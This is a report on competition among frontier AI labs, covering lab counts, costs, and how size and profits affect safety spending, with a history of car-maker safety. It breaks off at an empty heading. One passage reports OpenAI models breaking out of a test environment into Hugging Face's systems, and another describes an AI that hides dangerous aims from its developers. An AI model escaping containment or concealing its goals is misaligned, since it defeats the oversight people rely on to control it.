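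Corrigan (2025), in *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition*, warned that the American industry risked becoming a "digital monoculture", with a few developers making nearly identical products that share the same weaknesses. He noted that the best-funded companies had focused for years on ever-larger language models. The shared weaknesses matter for safety, but whether the design is dominant is a separate question.

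Frontier AI has a dominant design for the whole system, the transformer, though perhaps a temporary one, but no dominant design for individual layers, where hybrids are still gaining ground. This finding depends on a broad definition that counts a hybrid as a transformer as long as it keeps some attention layers. Under a definition that required every layer to use ordinary attention, the industry would have started to diverge again.

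### Counting the labs

In September 2023, GPT-4 was clearly ahead of other models, and OpenAI had most of the market. Fourteen months later, *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) reported that 16 labs had produced models better than the original GPT-4. Each lab's distance from the current leader is now more informative than an updated count, because the number of labs that have surpassed a model from March 2023 can only rise.

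Korinek and Vipra used ratings from Arena, then known as LMSYS. If one model leads another by d points, its chance of winning a vote is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

In November 2024 the fourth-placed lab, Anthropic, was 54 points behind OpenAI, a gap at which OpenAI's best model should win about 58 percent of votes against Anthropic's. If a lab counts as close to the frontier when its best model is at most 54 points behind the leader, four labs qualified that month: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic. In the week of 16 to 22 November 2026, at least six did: Google (1,527 points), Meta (1,511), Anthropic (1,506), Moonshot (1,488), Alibaba (1,484) and Z.ai (1,482). Google's best model would win only about 56 percent of votes against Z.ai's.

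OpenAI is very likely a seventh. It had no model in the overall top ten that week, and IT之家 lists only Chinese models below tenth place. But OpenAI had four of the top ten places for building websites, and Souissi also found that OpenAI's models do better on standardised tests than in users' votes.

Votes probably make the labs look more alike than they are, because any good model can handle an everyday request. IT之家 cautions that votes reflect users' preferences and not absolute ability. Harder tests produce larger gaps. In late October, Anthropic's best model scored 58 on the Artificial Analysis index, OpenAI's 57 and Google's 50, and these three labs made the six highest-scoring models. Moonshot's best scored 46. DeepSeek and Z.ai were far behind with 32, although Z.ai was close on Arena. Part of the gap comes from the choice of tests. The best open-weights model was 3 points behind the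 leader on the previous version of the index and 12 points behind on the new one.

Positions also change quickly. By early November a newer Google model had scored 60 and moved ahead of Anthropic's, according to Souissi. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max was fifth on Arena in early August, 13 points behind the leader, according to that week's *AI大模型周榜* from IT之家 (2026). By mid-November it was 26th and 43 points behind.

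The number of frontier AI labs in December 2026 depends on how they are counted. Three labs lead on difficult tasks, and at least six are close to the leader in users' votes. At least twelve make their own large general-purpose models, including the ten that IT之家 names across its rankings, Amazon, and the French company Mistral. Mistral released the weights of its trillion-parameter Large 4 in late October, and Amazon released Ergo, an open-weight model, on 1 December. Both companies were already making models, so neither is a new entrant.

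### Who has left and who has arrived

Few exits have been simple closures. Cohere, a Canadian developer, and Aleph Alpha, a German one, agreed to merge in September 2026 (Deutscher, 2026, *Cohere and Aleph Alpha agree to merge in reported $20B deal*). Neither company was near the top of the rankings.

Other exits are harder to see. In 2024 Microsoft licensed the technology of Inflection, a start-up that trained its own large models, and hired most of its staff. Amazon made a similar deal with Adept, and Google with Character.AI. All three start-ups continued to exist legally, so a count of firms would miss these exits. A lab can also stop frontier training and stay in business. Korinek and Vipra named China's 01.AI among the close competitors of late 2024. A few months later it stopped training very large models and began building products on other labs' models, including DeepSeek's.

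New companies keep forming, and the most prominent founders come from the established labs, as did the founders of the spinoffs that displaced early leaders in cars and semiconductors. Ilya Sutskever, formerly of OpenAI, founded Safe Superintelligence, and his former colleague Mira Murati founded Thinking Machines Lab. Jeff Dean, once Google's chief scientist, has raised $1.2 billion for Discovery Loop, which has hired 43 people, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Startups*. Raising money only prepares a company to enter the market, though, and none of these companies had a model in the top ten of Arena's overall ranking in November.

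Many of the strongest newcomers come from China. Six of the ten labs that IT之家 names are Chinese: Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Tencent, Xiaomi and Z.ai. Several of them release open weights, which makes entry easier for others. For example, the American company Cognition used reinforcement learning to build its SWE-2.1 coding model on an open-weights model from Moonshot, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Models & labs*. Cognition could therefore offer its own model without paying for pre-training. But it depends on Moonshot to keep releasing good models, so counting it as an independent frontier lab would be misleading.

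### Forces that favour a few large labs

Cost is the most obvious barrier to entry. Axios reported in late 2025 that training a frontier model could cost hundreds of millions of dollars and might soon approach $1 billion. Labs also need computing power for experiments and for serving customers, which they reserve years ahead.

Anthropic's plans became public on 26 October 2026, when it filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its sale of shares. Reports give different totals for its commitments because they count different things. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) puts future cloud computing purchases at $475 billion or more, and the total including chip leases at up to $750 billion. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) combines $417 billion in deals that begin in 2026 or 2027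 with $125 billion to $150 billion for capacity that begins between 2028 and 2031. *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that an amended filing on 10 November gave $900.9 billion for all purchase and lease obligations, most of it for computing.

Of that sum, $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 2026, or nearly $18 billion a quarter. Anthropic's revenue was $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and is growing fast enough to make the payments plausible. A newcomer without such sales would struggle to persuade suppliers to reserve similar capacity.

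Anthropic's accounts also show how a lab can spread development costs over more sales. In the first half of 2026, it had $16.28 billion in revenue. It spent $2.4 billion on computing to serve customers and $9.7 billion, about 60% of revenue, on computing for research and future models. A lab with a tenth of Anthropic's revenue that devoted the same share to research computing would have less than $1 billion for the half-year. Training a model costs the same however many people use it, so the smaller lab would have to accept a weaker model or rely on investors to make up the difference.

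Users give the leaders another advantage. Developers learn from users' requests and complaints where a model fails, and can use some of this material in training. Corrigan lists access to data, computing power, models and distribution as points where large technology companies can hold rivals back.

AI's growing role in AI research could have a stronger effect on concentration. Anthropic has said that Claude leads 26 percent of the company's internal AI research and development work. If a lab can use its best model to build the next one before rivals can buy access, a small lead may grow. Rivals also benefit from these models once labs sell access to them. The effect therefore depends on how long the leaders keep their strongest models to themselves and how much computing power rivals need to use them.

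Many labs are also tied to larger companies. Forlini reports that Amazon, Google and Microsoft supply Anthropic with computing power, compete with it, own stakes in it and buy its products. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that these suppliers might put their own computing needs first. Tech Policy Press' *Antitrust Enforcement Can Deflate the AI Bubble Before the Public Pays* argues that deals trading cloud services for shares tie promising labs to the firms they might otherwise displace. If the same few companies finance and supply several labs, the industry can be more concentrated than a list of its labs suggests.

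### Forces that keep the field crowded

Open-weight models limit how far a leading developer can pull ahead. Anyone who can afford the hardware can run and adapt DeepSeek's or Moonshot's models, and a customer with simple needs may not want to pay for anything better. The effect is weaker for difficult work, where open models were well behind in October.

Korinek and Vipra wrote in 2024 that prices seemed barely to cover the cost of running the models. They compared the market to Bertrand competition, in which firms selling near-identical products undercut one another until the price falls to cost. Prices have kept falling since then. According to IT之家's lists, Anthropic charges a fifth less for Claude Fable 5.2 than for Fable 5, and OpenAI made the same cut between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Yet Anthropic spent only about 15 percent of its revenue on computing to serve customers in the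 first half of 2026, so at least one lab can now charge far more than it costs to run its models. It spends most of the difference on research. Low prices help small developers find customers but make it harder for them to pay for their next model.

Customers can often change supplier. Business technology teams have avoided long commitments to any one model, according to Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones*, and several Wall Street banks want to offer their employees a choice. Anthropic has been trying to discourage switching. Kahn reports that it offers cheaper tokens to companies that sign multi-year contracts with a minimum spend. A lab can also cut off a customer that a rival has bought. SpaceX, which now includes Elon Musk's AI business, acquired the coding tool Cursor in 2026. OpenAI then announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it would stop supplying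 Cursor with models because it could not be confident SpaceX would respect its terms of service.

Plentiful capital has let newcomers survive for years without profits. xAI, founded in March 2023, reached the top three within 17 months, which Korinek and Vipra took as evidence that anyone willing to spend enough could contest the market. Its rise also shows how much the number of labs depends on investors' willingness to fund losses. ICLE, a research centre sceptical of early antitrust action, argues in *Don't Freeze the AI Race at the Starting Line* that the market has not tipped towards any one company and that regulators should wait for evidence of harm. The rankings support the first claim but can't settle whether regulators should wait, because a market with many competitors today can still depend on suppliers who could later favour a few firms.

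### What a bust could do

A fall in investment could remove labs much faster than product competition would. American railways are a common comparison. Fortune (2026) describes three booms and busts in railway construction between 1869 and 1896. Spending peaked in the early 1870s at nearly 5 percent of the country's output. By the early 1900s, seven groups controlled two-thirds of American track, according to Princeton CITP's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns*.

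In the Brookings Institution article *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* (2026), Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, warns that a railway-style bust in AI could let dominant firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act first.

Anthropic's contracts suggest how that might happen. Its customers can often reduce their use or leave with little notice, while it must pay for much of its computing power even if demand falls. If sales fell well short of its forecasts, it would need new investors, a buyer or easier terms from its suppliers. Google and Microsoft could support their AI work with profits from other businesses and might be able to buy a struggling rival cheaply. Anthropic is the example only because it has published its accounts. Axios reported that some analysts suspected OpenAI could run short of cash, and smaller labs may have less protection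 than either company.

A wave of lab failures would also hurt Google, Amazon and Microsoft, which are counting on the labs as customers and own shares in some of them. They would lose sales as well as the value of their investments. They would still be the most likely buyers of failing labs, but they might be less willing to buy. Competition authorities could also block a takeover, although the deals of 2024 showed that a company can acquire a lab's staff and technology without buying the lab. Models whose weights were already public would remain available after a bust, and Princeton CITP suggests that work on open-weights models could then support later innovation.

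A bust would count as a shakeout only if AI use kept growing while producers disappeared. This is quite possible, since investors could stop funding ever-larger models even as more people used the existing ones. The labs with the steadiest income would then outlast the rest.

### Has a shakeout begun?

The evidence does not show that a shakeout has begun. On the Arena measure, the number of labs near the frontier rose between 2024 and 2026. Most of the known exits were by companies that were never among the leaders, and newcomers can still raise large sums. Entering late has not yet hurt AI labs as much as it hurt tyre and television makers. Anthropic was founded six years after OpenAI, and Moonshot only in 2023.

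The count could be missing an early decline. Some companies stay on the lists after they stop pre-training, and the growth in Chinese labs could be offsetting exits elsewhere, just as new submarkets can hide a shakeout in older ones. A reliable test would need a yearly record of which firms still pre-train their own large models and how far each is from the leader. No such record exists for the whole industry.

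A shakeout among the labs that train the largest models nevertheless looks more likely than not. Research costs are rising, large labs can spread them over far more sales, and the shared design makes it easier for buyers to compare rivals on price. The timing and the number of survivors are unknown. Cheap capital could postpone a shakeout for years, and government support could keep unprofitable national labs in business. The first clear sign might be several well-funded labs giving up pre-training within a year or two and building on other companies' models, while the industry kept growing.

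## How a lab's size and profits affect its safety spending

A shakeout would probably leave frontier AI with larger and perhaps richer labs. It is hard to judge, even from present spending, whether they would spend more on safety, because labs disclose little and count different things as safety work.

### What labs spend now

In one week of July 2026, Anthropic classed 6 percent of the computing it used for AI research and development as safety work. The total excludes the chips that served customers. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor such figures from inside the company. It also expects the figures would change if labs agreed to slow down together, so the current share partly reflects what its rivals are doing.

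A small share of a large budget can still be a lot of money. Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing for research and future models in the first half of 2026. If safety took 6 percent of that, it cost roughly $580 million in six months, more than the $433 million the company spent on all computing and infrastructure in 2023 (You, *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*). The $580 million is uncertain because the 6 percent comes from one week in July, which may not represent the half-year before it.

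*OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a monitoring system OpenAI introduced in August 2026 for its riskiest work adds about 20 percent to the computing used by the work it covers. This percentage is relative to the monitored work, not to OpenAI's total computing. If the system covered 30 of every 100 chips in use, OpenAI would need six more chips for monitoring, and if it covered all 100, OpenAI would need 20 more. Calculating monitoring's share of OpenAI's total computing therefore requires knowing how much work the system covers.

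The overhead also leaves out the cost of delay. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and put its largest planned training run on hold. It said it would not bill customers for the monitoring, so the cost reduces its own margin. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two reasons for the new safeguards. OpenAI models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code, and early tests suggested that an unreleased model, Astra, might have critical hacking abilities. There is no sign that higher profits prompted the spending.

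A hypothetical example shows how much depends on the choice of total. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that labs publish a breakdown of their computing every two weeks. In one of their invented disclosures, a lab uses 21 percent of its computing to serve customers, 4 percent for classifiers that check for misuse, 64 percent for capability research and 4 percent for other research, while 7 percent sits idle. If all the other research is safety work, the lab could truthfully report any of these figures:

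| What the lab counts as safety | What it divides by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Safety research | All computing | 4% |
| Safety research | Research computing | 6% |
| Safety research and misuse classifiers | All computing | 8% |
| Misuse classifiers | Computing that serves customers | 19% |

The second and fourth results resemble the figures from Anthropic and OpenAI, but a single lab could produce both results without changing what it does. The resemblance is a coincidence and doesn't mean that the two companies spend alike.

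How safety is defined matters as much as the total spent on it. Dean and Larsen count work that improves both safety and capability as capability research, which lowers the reported safety share. Westover and Sheffield treat work that needs little computing as negligible. That makes sense for a limit on AI progress, but it would undercount safety effort, much of which consists of people reading transcripts and designing tests.

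Comparable figures for Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and the large Chinese labs do not seem to be public. Several of these companies publish safety policies and reports on how they tested new models, but these documents seldom include the cost of the work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's researchers are writing code faster and running more experiments with the help of AI agents, but this does not show what share of the research is on safety.

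### What became of OpenAI's 20 percent pledge

OpenAI announced its four-year pledge in July 2023 along with a new team, Superalignment, that would use the computing power to find ways to control AI systems much more capable than people. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike led the team until May 2024, when both left the company and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members to other groups. Leike wrote that the team had at times been "struggling for compute". Fortune reported that month, citing several people familiar with the matter, that the team had never received the promised computing power and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests.

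The four years do not end until July 2027, but the team that was to use the computing no longer exists. OpenAI does not seem to have published how much it has given to similar work since.

Even if OpenAI delivered all the computing it pledged, the amount would be small at the company's present size. You estimates that OpenAI's computing spending triples every year. At that rate it would grow 27-fold in three years, so a fifth of the 2023 level would be less than 1 percent of the 2026 level. The pledge was generous in 2023 because it covered a fifth of all the computing OpenAI had. A commitment to a fixed amount matters less as a lab grows. A lab could instead commit a percentage of its computing, which would grow with the lab but be harder to deliver when chips are scarce.

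### One large lab or four smaller ones

The argument for size is that a lab can use one piece of safety research to protect all its users. A simple example with invented numbers shows what this implies. Suppose that a firm's chance of a serious accident is

p = 0.1k / (k + s),

where s is the firm's safety spending and k is $10 million. A firm that spends nothing has a 10 percent chance of an accident. Spending $10 million cuts the chance to 5 percent, and halving it again takes another $20 million.

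Let E be what an accident would cost the firm in damages, fines and lost customers. The firm wants the lowest possible total of safety spending and expected loss, s + pE. As with cost-cutting research, it keeps spending until the last dollar only just pays for itself, which happens when

s = √(0.1kE) − k.

A firm that would lose $10 billion in an accident spends $90 million on safety and has a 1 percent chance of an accident. Four such firms spend $360 million in total.

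If the four firms merged and served all their users with one model, an accident would cost the merged firm $40 billion, so it would spend $190 million on safety and its risk would be 0.5 percent. Total spending would fall by almost half, yet each user would face half the previous risk, because the merged firm would pay only once for research that the separate firms had largely duplicated, and would do more of it.

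Safety spending also falls as a share of revenue. If each of the four firms had $5 billion in revenue, the share drops from 1.8 percent before the merger to 0.95 percent afterwards. A lower share after a shakeout would therefore not prove that the survivors had become careless.

The merger makes accidents rarer but larger. Before the merger, the chance of at least one accident was about 4 percent if accidents at the four firms were independent, and an accident at one firm would affect a quarter of the users. After the merger, the chance of an accident is 0.5 percent, but it would affect all users. The expected loss falls from $400 million to $200 million, but anyone who thinks a single $40 billion disaster is much worse than four separate $10 billion ones should value the improvement less.

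The gain also depends on how effectively safety spending reduces risk. In the formula, doubling k + s halves the risk. If doubling it cut the risk by only 30 percent, the merger would make each user about 37 percent safer instead of 50 percent. A large lab may also train models more dangerous than any a small lab could afford to train, and its risk would then start above 10 percent.

Firms could get the same benefit without merging. If the four jointly funded one research programme and counted all their losses, they would spend the same $190 million. But if each could freely use the others' results and they had no agreement to share the cost, total spending would fall to $90 million, because each firm would consider only its own $10 billion loss and hope that another would pay. The risk would then stay at 1 percent.

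### Losses that a lab does not bear

In this example, a merger makes users safer only if an accident costs the merged firm more than it would have cost one of the separate firms. The merged firm must bear more than $10 billion, or a quarter, of the $40 billion loss. If bankruptcy or a legal limit on damages capped its loss at $10 billion, it would spend $90 million on safety, the same as each separate firm did, and its risk would stay at 1 percent. The industry's total safety spending would fall by three-quarters.

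Weak competition could have the same effect, because fewer customers would leave after an accident. The merged firm could lose half as much per user as the smaller firms did and still have reason to be safer than they were. If it lost less than a quarter as much per user, it would take more risk than any of them.

Catastrophic harm makes the gap between private and public interests far wider. If an accident would do $4 trillion of damage, someone who counted all of it would spend $1.99 billion on prevention, reducing the risk to 0.05 percent. A firm with only $40 billion to lose would spend $190 million and accept ten times that risk. A firm with $400 billion to lose would spend about $620 million and accept a risk of about 0.16 percent. Size helps because a more valuable company has more to lose, but even the larger firm accepts about three times the risk that society should.

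### Safety when a lab's customers compete

The size of a lab's loss also depends on the businesses that buy its models. Tsoy models one provider and several competing client firms. The provider first decides how much safety training to do, then bargains with each client over a fee. The clients can add safety training with their own data before they decide how much to sell. More training data reduces the chance of an accident, though each extra example helps less than the one before. The more a client uses the model, the more accidents occur.

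Tsoy's formula for sales gives a rough estimate of how much a client gains by being safer than its rival. Suppose two clients each have costs of 0.4 per unit, on a scale where 1 is the most any buyer would pay, and safety training cuts one client's costs to 0.3. If their products are moderately similar (0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1), that client's profit rises by 49 percent before it pays for the training, and its rival's profit falls by 11 percent. The rival's loss is about a fifth of the first client's gain. If the products are nearly identical (0.9), the loss is more than a third of the gain.

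Competing firms invest more than would be best for the industry's profits, because each ignores the loss its investment causes its rival. A single owner of both firms would count that loss and invest less. The competing firms don't necessarily invest more than the public would want.

The provider has a weaker incentive to invest in safety because it pays for safety training before bargaining begins, and each client keeps part of the benefit. In the main version of the model, the provider is not liable for accidents, and they don't damage its reputation. Tsoy reports that making the provider liable leads to a similar analysis.

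The main model has only one provider, so it cannot show what happens as labs disappear. But it suggests that a lab with fewer rivals could probably bargain for more of the benefit from its safety work, which would give it more reason to invest. Labs also sell their own coding tools and agents, however, and if these drove client firms out of business, the competition that encourages clients to invest could weaken.

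Tsoy also finds that minimum safety standards raise investment, but that strict ones reduce profits and could make a provider leave the market. A strict standard could therefore contribute to consolidation. Its effect on users' safety would depend on which provider left.

Tsoy's model covers only lower-impact errors. It assumes that more safety training never makes the product less useful, and that a firm can have an accident, pay for it and carry on. An AI system that hid dangerous aims from its developers would break these assumptions. More examples of good behaviour might only teach it to hide those aims better, and customers could not punish the firm for a catastrophe that killed them.

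### When a firm runs short of money

In the size example, a firm that can borrow will spend $90 million on safety whether or not it had a profitable year, because the spending pays for itself. Profits matter when the firm cannot raise the money or has little left to lose. If a struggling lab's owners stood to lose only $1 billion in an accident because creditors and victims would bear the rest, the formula implies safety spending of about $22 million and a 3.2 percent risk of an accident. A weak firm could also spend more on safety, since its managers may fear that one accident would put it out of business.

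Airlines are a useful test of how profits affect safety because accident records are public and profits vary widely. In *Profitability and Product Quality*, Nancy Rose (1990) followed 35 large American passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986. She compared each airline's accident rate with the previous year's operating margin (the share of revenue left after operating costs), controlling for differences such as experience and type of route. A margin five percentage points higher was associated with an accident rate about 5 percent lower, and the relationship was strongest among smaller airlines.

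Devra Golbe had reached a different result in *Safety and Profits in the Airline Industry* (1986). She argued that theory could not predict whether profitable airlines would be safer, so she examined data on the major American trunk airlines before deregulation in 1978. She found no statistically significant evidence that the less profitable ones had more accidents, and if anything her estimates suggested they had fewer.

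The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Golbe's airlines were all large, and Rose found the weakest relationship among large airlines. Before 1978 the government also controlled fares and routes, which protected airlines from crises that might have led them to neglect maintenance. Accidents are rare, so a study of about a dozen companies could easily miss a modest effect. Rose had more airlines and three decades of data, so her result is probably the better guide to smaller firms under financial pressure. Neither study proves that low profits cause accidents, because bad management could produce both.

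Money and safety are also linked in other industries. In *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (2016), Jonathan Cohn and Malcolm Wardlaw found that injury rates at American firms rose with debt and after unexpected falls in cash flow, and fell when more cash came in. A windfall gives a firm more money without making its managers any better, so the effect of cash helps separate the role of money from that of good management.

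The same reasoning suggests that small and heavily indebted labs are most likely to cut safety work in a shakeout. The leading labs have more protection. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates from the company's prospectus that Anthropic had raised $141 billion by October 2026 and still held $131 billion of it. He puts its cash flow for the first half of the year at $3.9 billion. However, its computing commitments are several times its reserves, so the money would not last if revenue collapsed.

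A collapse in demand would threaten safety researchers and outside testers more than the computing used for safety work, because salaries are easier to cut than computing contracts. Anthropic, for example, has long-term computing contracts, so a fall in demand would leave it with spare chips. It could run safety experiments on them at little extra cost, though capability research would compete for the same chips. Even a lab short of cash could therefore report that safety's share of its computing had risen while it laid off the researchers needed to use that computing well.

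### Safety teams after cuts and sales

There is no well-documented case of a leading frontier lab cutting its safety team because it was running out of money. The closest examples are cuts at larger technology companies and cuts after changes of ownership.

Twitter is the clearest case of cuts after a sale. Elon Musk bought the company in October 2022 and dismissed about half of its staff within weeks. The deal left the company with about $13 billion of debt. The cuts eliminated a team that studied bias and other harms in Twitter's own algorithms. Australia's online safety regulator later reported that the company had cut its trust and safety staff by 30 percent overall and its trust and safety engineers by 80 percent. Debt and falling advertising revenue gave Musk a reason to save money, but he also disagreed with the previous managers about the purpose of safety work, so a buyer with other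 views might have cut elsewhere.

xAI, Musk's AI lab, shows why the timing of a sale can mislead. SpaceX bought it in February 2026, and that month The Verge quoted a former employee who described safety at xAI as a "dead org". But The Washington Post reported that the safety team had consisted of only two or three people for most of 2025. The team was evidently tiny before the sale, and joining a much larger company cannot have caused that.

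Some highly profitable companies have also closed such teams. Microsoft's ethics and society team had about 30 people in 2020. The company cut it to about seven in 2022 and eliminated it in March 2023, according to the newsletter Platformer. Microsoft earned more than $70 billion that financial year, and it kept a separate office for responsible AI policy. Meta broke up its Responsible AI team later in 2023 and moved most of its members to groups that built generative AI products. OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team while investors were eager to fund the company.

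These cases suggest that profits allow a company to keep a safety team but don't give it a reason to. The cases are a weak basis for estimating how often companies cut safety teams, since journalists are more likely to report that a company has closed a team than that it has expanded one. A closure can also look like a bigger loss than it is if the team's members continue similar work elsewhere in the company, although they then have less independence from the managers whose products they test.

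### What a public listing could change

Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public in November 2026, in what could be the largest such sale ever. A listing gives a lab access to more capital but exposes it to investors who watch its quarterly results. Safety research is an easy expense to postpone because a cut raises profits immediately, while any harm may come years later or never.

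Research on listed companies gives some reason to worry that stock market pressure reduces safety spending. In *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety*, Judson Caskey and Bugra Ozel (2017) found that injuries at American workplaces were more common when the owner met or narrowly beat analysts' profit forecasts than when it missed them or beat them comfortably. One would expect this pattern if managers saved on safety to reach a target. In *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety*, Cohn, Wardlaw and Nicole Nestoriak (2021) found that injury rates fell after private equity firms took public companies private. Both studies concern injuries to employees, which a company notices and partly pays for. Companies may be more tempted to save on safety when the harm would fall on outsiders.

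Anthropic has tried to limit this pressure through its legal structure. It is a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. Its stated purpose is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can generally elect and remove a majority of the directors. The co-founders will control 50.1 percent of the votes on other shareholder matters. Outside investors would therefore struggle to force a cut in safety spending.

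However, the structure does not require Anthropic to spend any particular amount on safety. Mowshowitz, a writer who follows the AI industry, thinks the founders will largely run the company for as long as they stay and can overrule the trust with the employees' support. If he is right, safety spending would depend mainly on the founders' judgement. He also thinks the prospectus plays down how much Anthropic would sacrifice for safety, and concludes that the company will not slow down unless the rest of the industry does. A prospectus has to attract investors, so it may understate what the founders would do in an emergency. But investors who bought shares on those terms could reasonably object to a long and costly pause.

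Two Chinese labs, Z.ai and MiniMax, listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, but there is little public information on their safety staff before or after. A listing could make such comparisons easier in future. Dean and Larsen recommend that labs eventually include their computing breakdowns in financial disclosures, where false statements can bring liability, and that an outside auditor check them. They estimate that strong auditing could keep the error to about 6 percent even if companies tried to exploit the rules. If they mean 6 percent of all computing, the error could still exceed everything a lab like Anthropic now spends on safety research.

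## Car makers: what an established oligopoly spent on safety

American car makers in the 1950s had most of the advantages that a shakeout is supposed to give survivors. They were large and profitable, faced little threat from newcomers, and built cars of much the same design. Closed cars had risen from about a tenth of American production in 1919 to 85 percent in 1927, and the closed steel body soon became standard. By 1956 only five makers of any size remained, and three of them, General Motors (GM), Ford and Chrysler, had about 95 percent of new-car registrations. If size and profit were enough to make companies invest in safety, these three should have done so without prompting.

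### What the makers knew

GM began crashing cars into barriers in 1934, according to CBT News. But much of the best research on how people get hurt came from outside the industry. Hugh DeHaven, a Cornell researcher, studied people who had survived falls and plane crashes. He concluded that a vehicle should hold its passengers in place, as packaging holds fragile goods.

*Seat Belts* (Ronan, 1979), a history prepared for the federal road-safety agency, describes how DeHaven's idea reached cars. Police and doctors in several areas filled in detailed forms about crashes, and Cornell published the first results in December 1954. People thrown out of a car were more than twice as likely to suffer a significant injury as those who stayed inside. Many drivers believed that being thrown clear would save them. Cornell suggested seat belts and stronger door latches.

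Ford and Chrysler together gave the Cornell project $600,000 between 1955 and 1957, half of its budget, while GM refused to contribute. Ford also compared 81 crashed cars that had seat belts with 81 similar ones without them, and found about 60 percent less injury in the cars with belts. It matched the cars and the crashes but apparently not the occupants, so the figure is only a rough estimate of how much the belts helped.

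In 1955 a committee of the car makers' trade association, chaired by someone from GM, studied seat belts and concluded that they were not essential and that makers could not justify offering them even as an option. Ford and Chrysler rejected the report, and the association never published it. If Ford and Chrysler had accepted it, the three companies could have kept factory-approved belts out of nearly every American car. The government later accused the makers of jointly holding back pollution controls in much the same way.

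### Ford's 1956 safety package

Ford made three safety features standard on its 1956 cars: stronger door latches, a steering wheel that gave way in a crash, and a mirror less likely to shatter. Padding and seat belts were optional. Fitting belts to every seat would have cost Ford about $25 a car, or more than $37 million over the 1.5 million cars it hoped to sell, and managers did not know whether buyers wanted them. Ford set aside a third of its $21.8 million advertising budget to promote safety. By March 1956 it had returned to style and performance in its new advertisements.

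The industry's conclusion that "safety doesn't sell", reported in The Henry Ford's *1956 Ford Ad, "You'll Be Safer in a '56 Ford!"*, is stronger than the sales figures support. Ronan reports that Ford's factory sales fell 25.5 percent from the record year of 1955, but the whole industry's fell 26.6 percent, and Ford's market share rose slightly, from 27.6 to 28.4 percent. Ford said that one buyer in seven ordered seat belts, though Ronan also gives a count of 11.2 percent. About 45 percent ordered padding, whereas only 4 percent had ordered power steering in its first year. Ford needed 1,000 buckles a day from suppliers used to making about 50 a month.

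Market share can't show what would have happened without the campaign. But GM had restyled its Chevrolets that year and Ford had hardly changed its cars, so holding its share was a fair result for Ford. *1956 Ford Lifeguard Design, Pioneer in Auto Safety*, from Mac's Motor City Garage, also finds little evidence of lost sales and suggests that most buyers ignored the message. That seems about right. Safety attracted some customers, but not enough for Ford to overtake Chevrolet, and more than eight in ten buyers did without seat belts.

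Ralph Nader, the lawyer who became the industry's best-known critic, claimed that GM executives pressed Ford to end the campaign. Ronan repeats the claim but offers little independent proof. GM had a motive, because advertisements about crashes might win Ford some of GM's customers and might also make people less keen to buy any car. With half the market, GM would bear half of any fall in total sales, which a maker with 2 percent could have ignored. Concentration therefore gave GM a reason to keep buyers from thinking about safety.

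Rivalry also helped, because GM decided to offer seat belts as an option in late 1955, after Ford had begun advertising them. But when Consumers Union, an independent testing group, tried 39 brands in early 1956, two-thirds failed its minimum standards, including belts sold as options on GM's Chevrolets and Pontiacs.

The best belt of the period came from Volvo, a much smaller company. Nils Bohlin, who had designed ejector seats for aircraft, developed a belt for Volvo that crossed both the chest and the hips and fastened at one point beside the hip. Volvo began fitting it in 1959, when the company built fewer than 100,000 cars a year and GM built about three million. Volvo's managers evidently thought that safety was worth the money at that scale. They also let other makers use the patent for free, so people who never bought a Volvo benefited too.

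### What General Motors spent

On 13 July 1965 a Senate subcommittee led by Abraham Ribicoff questioned GM's chairman, Frederic Donner, and its president, James Roche. Senator Robert Kennedy asked how much the company spent on safety research. Donner replied that GM did not know how to add it up, because the spending was scattered across the company. Roche eventually put it at $1.25 million for the previous year. Kennedy then made the two men state GM's annual profit, which was $1.7 billion.

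The $1.25 million in this famous comparison covered only research outside the company. Quillette's *Lessons for Big Tech from Ralph Nader’s ‘Sack of Detroit’* (2021), by the historian Kenneth Whyte, reports that GM later put its total spending on safety research, testing, engineering and driver training at $193 million a year. That is more than 150 times Roche's figure and about 11 percent of GM's profit, rather than the 0.07 percent the comparison implies.

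Whyte opposed the law that followed the hearings, and Indie Auto's *Whyte’s The Sack of Detroit gives auto history a hard-core libertarian spin* (2021) criticises his book for its politics. But his account of the hearing is critical of GM, and the correction to Roche's figure seems sound. The larger figure is more doubtful, because GM produced it after a public humiliation and "engineering" could include work on brakes and steering that any usable car needs. GM probably spent an amount between the two figures on protecting people in crashes, but nobody can say how much without a breakdown.

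GM was known for its tight financial controls, yet its two most senior executives had no total for its safety spending, so they apparently did not manage safety as a goal of its own. Time reported that none of the GM executives at the hearing had seen a Cornell survey that rated the company's door hinges worse than those of other makers.

Donner's defence was that customers decided how much safety to buy. In testimony quoted by the Cry Wolf Project, which collects past industry statements, he argued that a device should normally stay optional until a very high proportion of customers chose it. That is reasonable for a radio, but a buyer in 1965 could not compare how two cars would perform in a crash, and many buyers still had false ideas about seat belts. Demand was weak partly because of what the makers had chosen not to tell people.

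### Pressure from outside

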